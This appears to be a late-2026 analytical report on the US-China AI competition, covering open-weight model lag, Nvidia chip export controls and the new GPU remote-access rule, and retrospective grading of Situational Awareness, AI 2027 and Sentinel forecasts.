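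Huxiu's *中美AI产业未来的三种推演* (2026), a Chinese essay on possible futures for the Chinese and US AI industries, considers the commercial interests on both sides of the debate over open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others asked Washington not to restrict these models too early. Anthropic did not sign the request. The essay points out that Nvidia and the cloud companies want models to spread because that sells computing, while companies that charge for closed models emphasise the danger of irreversible release, which the essay still considers real.

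The essay also questions whether open weights are a commercial victory for China. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, but less than 4% of customers' spending on the developer platform Vercel. The essay reports that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell a hundredfold in three years, or about 4.6-fold a year. It predicts that many model companies will fail or merge by the end of 2028 unless someone achieves AGI first. If that is right, today's supply of open models depends on companies that may not survive, a risk that none of the scenarios in the table includes.

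Another objection is that a long American lead might itself be dangerous. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on AI, said in a Foreign Affairs podcast interview carried by CFR that a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising. His evidence is that the only country to use atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly. One case is weak evidence, and powerful AI may not deter its owners' rivals as bombs do. Anthropic argues the reverse, that China is most likely to negotiate over safety when the United States is far ahead, and that companies in a close race will skip precautions. *AI 2027* is less sure that the leader would be cautious, since the managers of OpenBrain, the leading company in its scenario, see no reason to stop when they are winning.

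An anonymous commentary on a repost of *AI Global Scenario-Planning* takes a Chinese point of view. It gives "China's AI+ World" a 40% chance and "America's AI Century" 25%, arguing that most of the value of AI will go to those who use it widely. The commentary doesn't explain how it arrived at these probabilities, and it counts a growing working-age population among China's strengths, although that population has been shrinking for years. Its main argument holds without the probabilities or the population claim, since a country that mainly wants AI for factories and logistics can do well with models that are six months old.

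### Chip controls in late 2026

American chip policy has moved in both directions since Anthropic's paper. The administration had allowed some sales to China of the H200, the best Nvidia chip of the generation before Blackwell. In July, Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) cited the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler as saying that only a very small quantity had reached China. In November, Nvidia stopped shipping the chips it had licences for, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cited a call between Nvidia's interim chief executive and investors.

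The obstacle was Beijing's restrictions on importing the chips. Anthropic's scenarios assume that China will take all the American chips it can get, so its supply depends on American export rules and smuggling. If Beijing prefers to protect its own chipmakers, Chinese developers could be short of chips even under loose American rules. They might also buy fewer Nvidia chips at home and rent more abroad.

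Washington acted against renting in the same week. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was legal because the controls covered the sale of chips and not remote access to them. In January the House had passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not followed. The Commerce Department then did much of it by regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the main provisions, in force since 19 November:

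- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes.
- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there.
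- The government formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

The threshold for "significant" computing is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H800 or H100 manages about 1,000 trillion operations with 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000, and the limit is

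$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ chips}$$

A foreign data centre could still offer Chinese customers the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but not the 2,048 it used for V3. With 750 chips, V3's final training run would take five months instead of two. A model needing four times as much computing, which is a low estimate for Kimi K3, would take about 20 months and be obsolete by the time it was finished. If the government can enforce the rule, it would slow a repeat of R1 and do more to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips to train models that match today's best.

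Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing to Chinese customers, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, and that Trump suggested the delay might have been meant to protect relations with China. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation (BIS, 2026).

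ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports that Trump also told Fox News he would let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better. Such a policy would keep China a chip generation behind while steadily increasing the computing power it can buy. It suits someone who cares about the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, but not someone who wants to keep China's computing power below a fixed threshold.

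Neither of Anthropic's scenarios had prevailed by early December. The new rule meets one of Anthropic's requests, and the joint advisory on distillation partly meets another. Senate bills to track chips and to make the Netherlands and Japan match American controls were still pending.

### Two years after Situational Awareness

A scorecard published in June 2026 graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions. It rated three as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. The only clear miss was the prediction that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave the United States a durable advantage. The author, who used Claude for much of the research and drafting, put the best open models three to six months behind the closed ones, citing Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4. Qwen 3.7 Max is a doubtful example because it belongs to a line whose 2025 version Alibaba sold only as a service,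 but DeepSeek V4 is enough to support the point.

Aschenbrenner's geopolitical argument depends on this prediction. He expected secrecy to hold China back far more than chip controls would. He therefore argued that the government should treat algorithms and weights as state secrets, and that the country that protected them could turn its lead into lasting power. If a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, protecting the original gives the country little more than those few months of lead.

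If Chinese algorithms trail by three to eight months, as Chinese models do, Aschenbrenner's own formula implies that China needs only 1.3 to 2.2 times as much computing to keep up, not the 10 to 100 times he predicted. The factor could be smaller, because some of the models' lag must come from the shortage of chips. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic regarded chips as China's main constraint, whereas Aschenbrenner had considered algorithms the bigger barrier.

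Readers defended Aschenbrenner's prediction on two grounds. First, investors are still putting enormous sums into closed models, so they evidently think secrecy protects something. Second, the best models have remained closed, which is all that a narrow reading of the prediction requires. The scorecard's author accepted that "fading" and "no durable advantage" are separate claims, and would reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. But the investment is weak evidence about secrecy. Aschenbrenner needed companies to be able to keep others from catching up, and a company can earn a great deal from being six months ahead without that ability.

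Defenders could more fairly point out that his conditions were never met. He had expected the secrets to leak, and his argument implies that Chinese labs would then follow closely, though R1 arrived sooner than he predicted.

His forecast of spending scored highest on the scorecard, and investment has exceeded it. He was right about the cost of staying ahead, but wrong to assume that following would cost nearly the same.

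### AI 2027 after its first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, compares the numerical predictions for 2025 in the group's scenario with what happened and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifts that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group also says its forecast timelines lengthened during 2025, but that revision concerned timing, not China.

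The qualitative grades omit China's lag and open models, but they include a correction about the race among American companies. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and the group now estimates the gap between the top companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company could still be called the leader, because each was ahead in different areas.

Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison for the settings that the group did not grade.

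| Setting | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag, mid-2026 | 6 months | About 3 months for Kimi K3 on a general index; 6 to 8 for other models in CAISI's tests |
| China's share of world compute | 12% in mid-2026 | About an eighth at the end of 2025 |
| Lag of the best open model, early 2026 | 8 to 10 months | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter count |
| Chinese AI companies, mid-2026 | Beijing begins to nationalise research and pool chips | Rival companies, two of them newly listed on the stock market |

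The scenario's numbers for China have been largely accurate, but open models did better than it predicted, and Beijing has not merged its laboratories. OpenAI saw Z.ai's stock-market listing as a sign that the government would turn model builders into national infrastructure, but selling shares to the public is far from nationalisation.

The AI Futures Project did not count chips rented abroad when it estimated China's supply, though Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on such chips. China's share of the world's chips therefore understates the share its companies could use, at least until the November rule.

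The correction about American companies could change the plot more than any correction about China. OpenBrain is afraid to pause because DeepCent is two months behind. With several American companies within two months of each other, each would have the same reason not to pause even if China had no AI industry. A long lead over China would give the United States time for safety work only if the American companies paused together.

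The slower pace also weakens the scenario's case for an American victory. The revised decisive period extends to mid-2030, when the group expected weakly enforced export controls to leave almost no American lead. However, the group graded only 2025, and later progress could move the dates again.

### Forecasts with dates

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale risks, has published two forecasts relevant to lag. In April 2026 its members estimated when an open model would reach the level of Claude Mythos. Their average date was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Later, Sentinel gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65 to 80%, that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's general index, a score it described as the level of Claude Fable.

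A reader asked whether the forecasters had become more pessimistic between the two forecasts. The forecasters replied that the forecasts were consistent, since Mythos and Fable were at a similar level, and that a chip shortage might stop Chinese developers from continuing the trend. The two questions also have different criteria, since an American open model would satisfy the April question and a closed Chinese model would satisfy the later one.

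The April forecast looks accurate so far, but whether it has come true depends on what "the level of Mythos" means. Raschka's comparison puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, level with Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability. If Fable and Mythos are equivalent, an open model reached that level six weeks before the forecast's average date. The evidence on hacking, the skill that made Mythos famous, is mixed. Z.ai's newest open model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in September, but Kimi K3 had done badly on the government testers' browser tasks in July.

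The March 2027 question sets a threshold of 160 on Epoch AI's index, so a simple projection is possible. The best open Chinese score rose from 142.2 in May 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 10 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 160 in early February 2027. At the rate between V3 and Kimi K2.5, nearly 14 points a year, it would reach 160 in late November 2026. Both dates are before the deadline, and a probability of 73% leaves a reasonable allowance for the chip shortage.

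K3.1 Pro's result makes success look more likely than that. But the result comes from Artificial Analysis's index, and the question is about Epoch AI's index. Open Chinese models have also tended to do worse relative to other models when testers change the questions.
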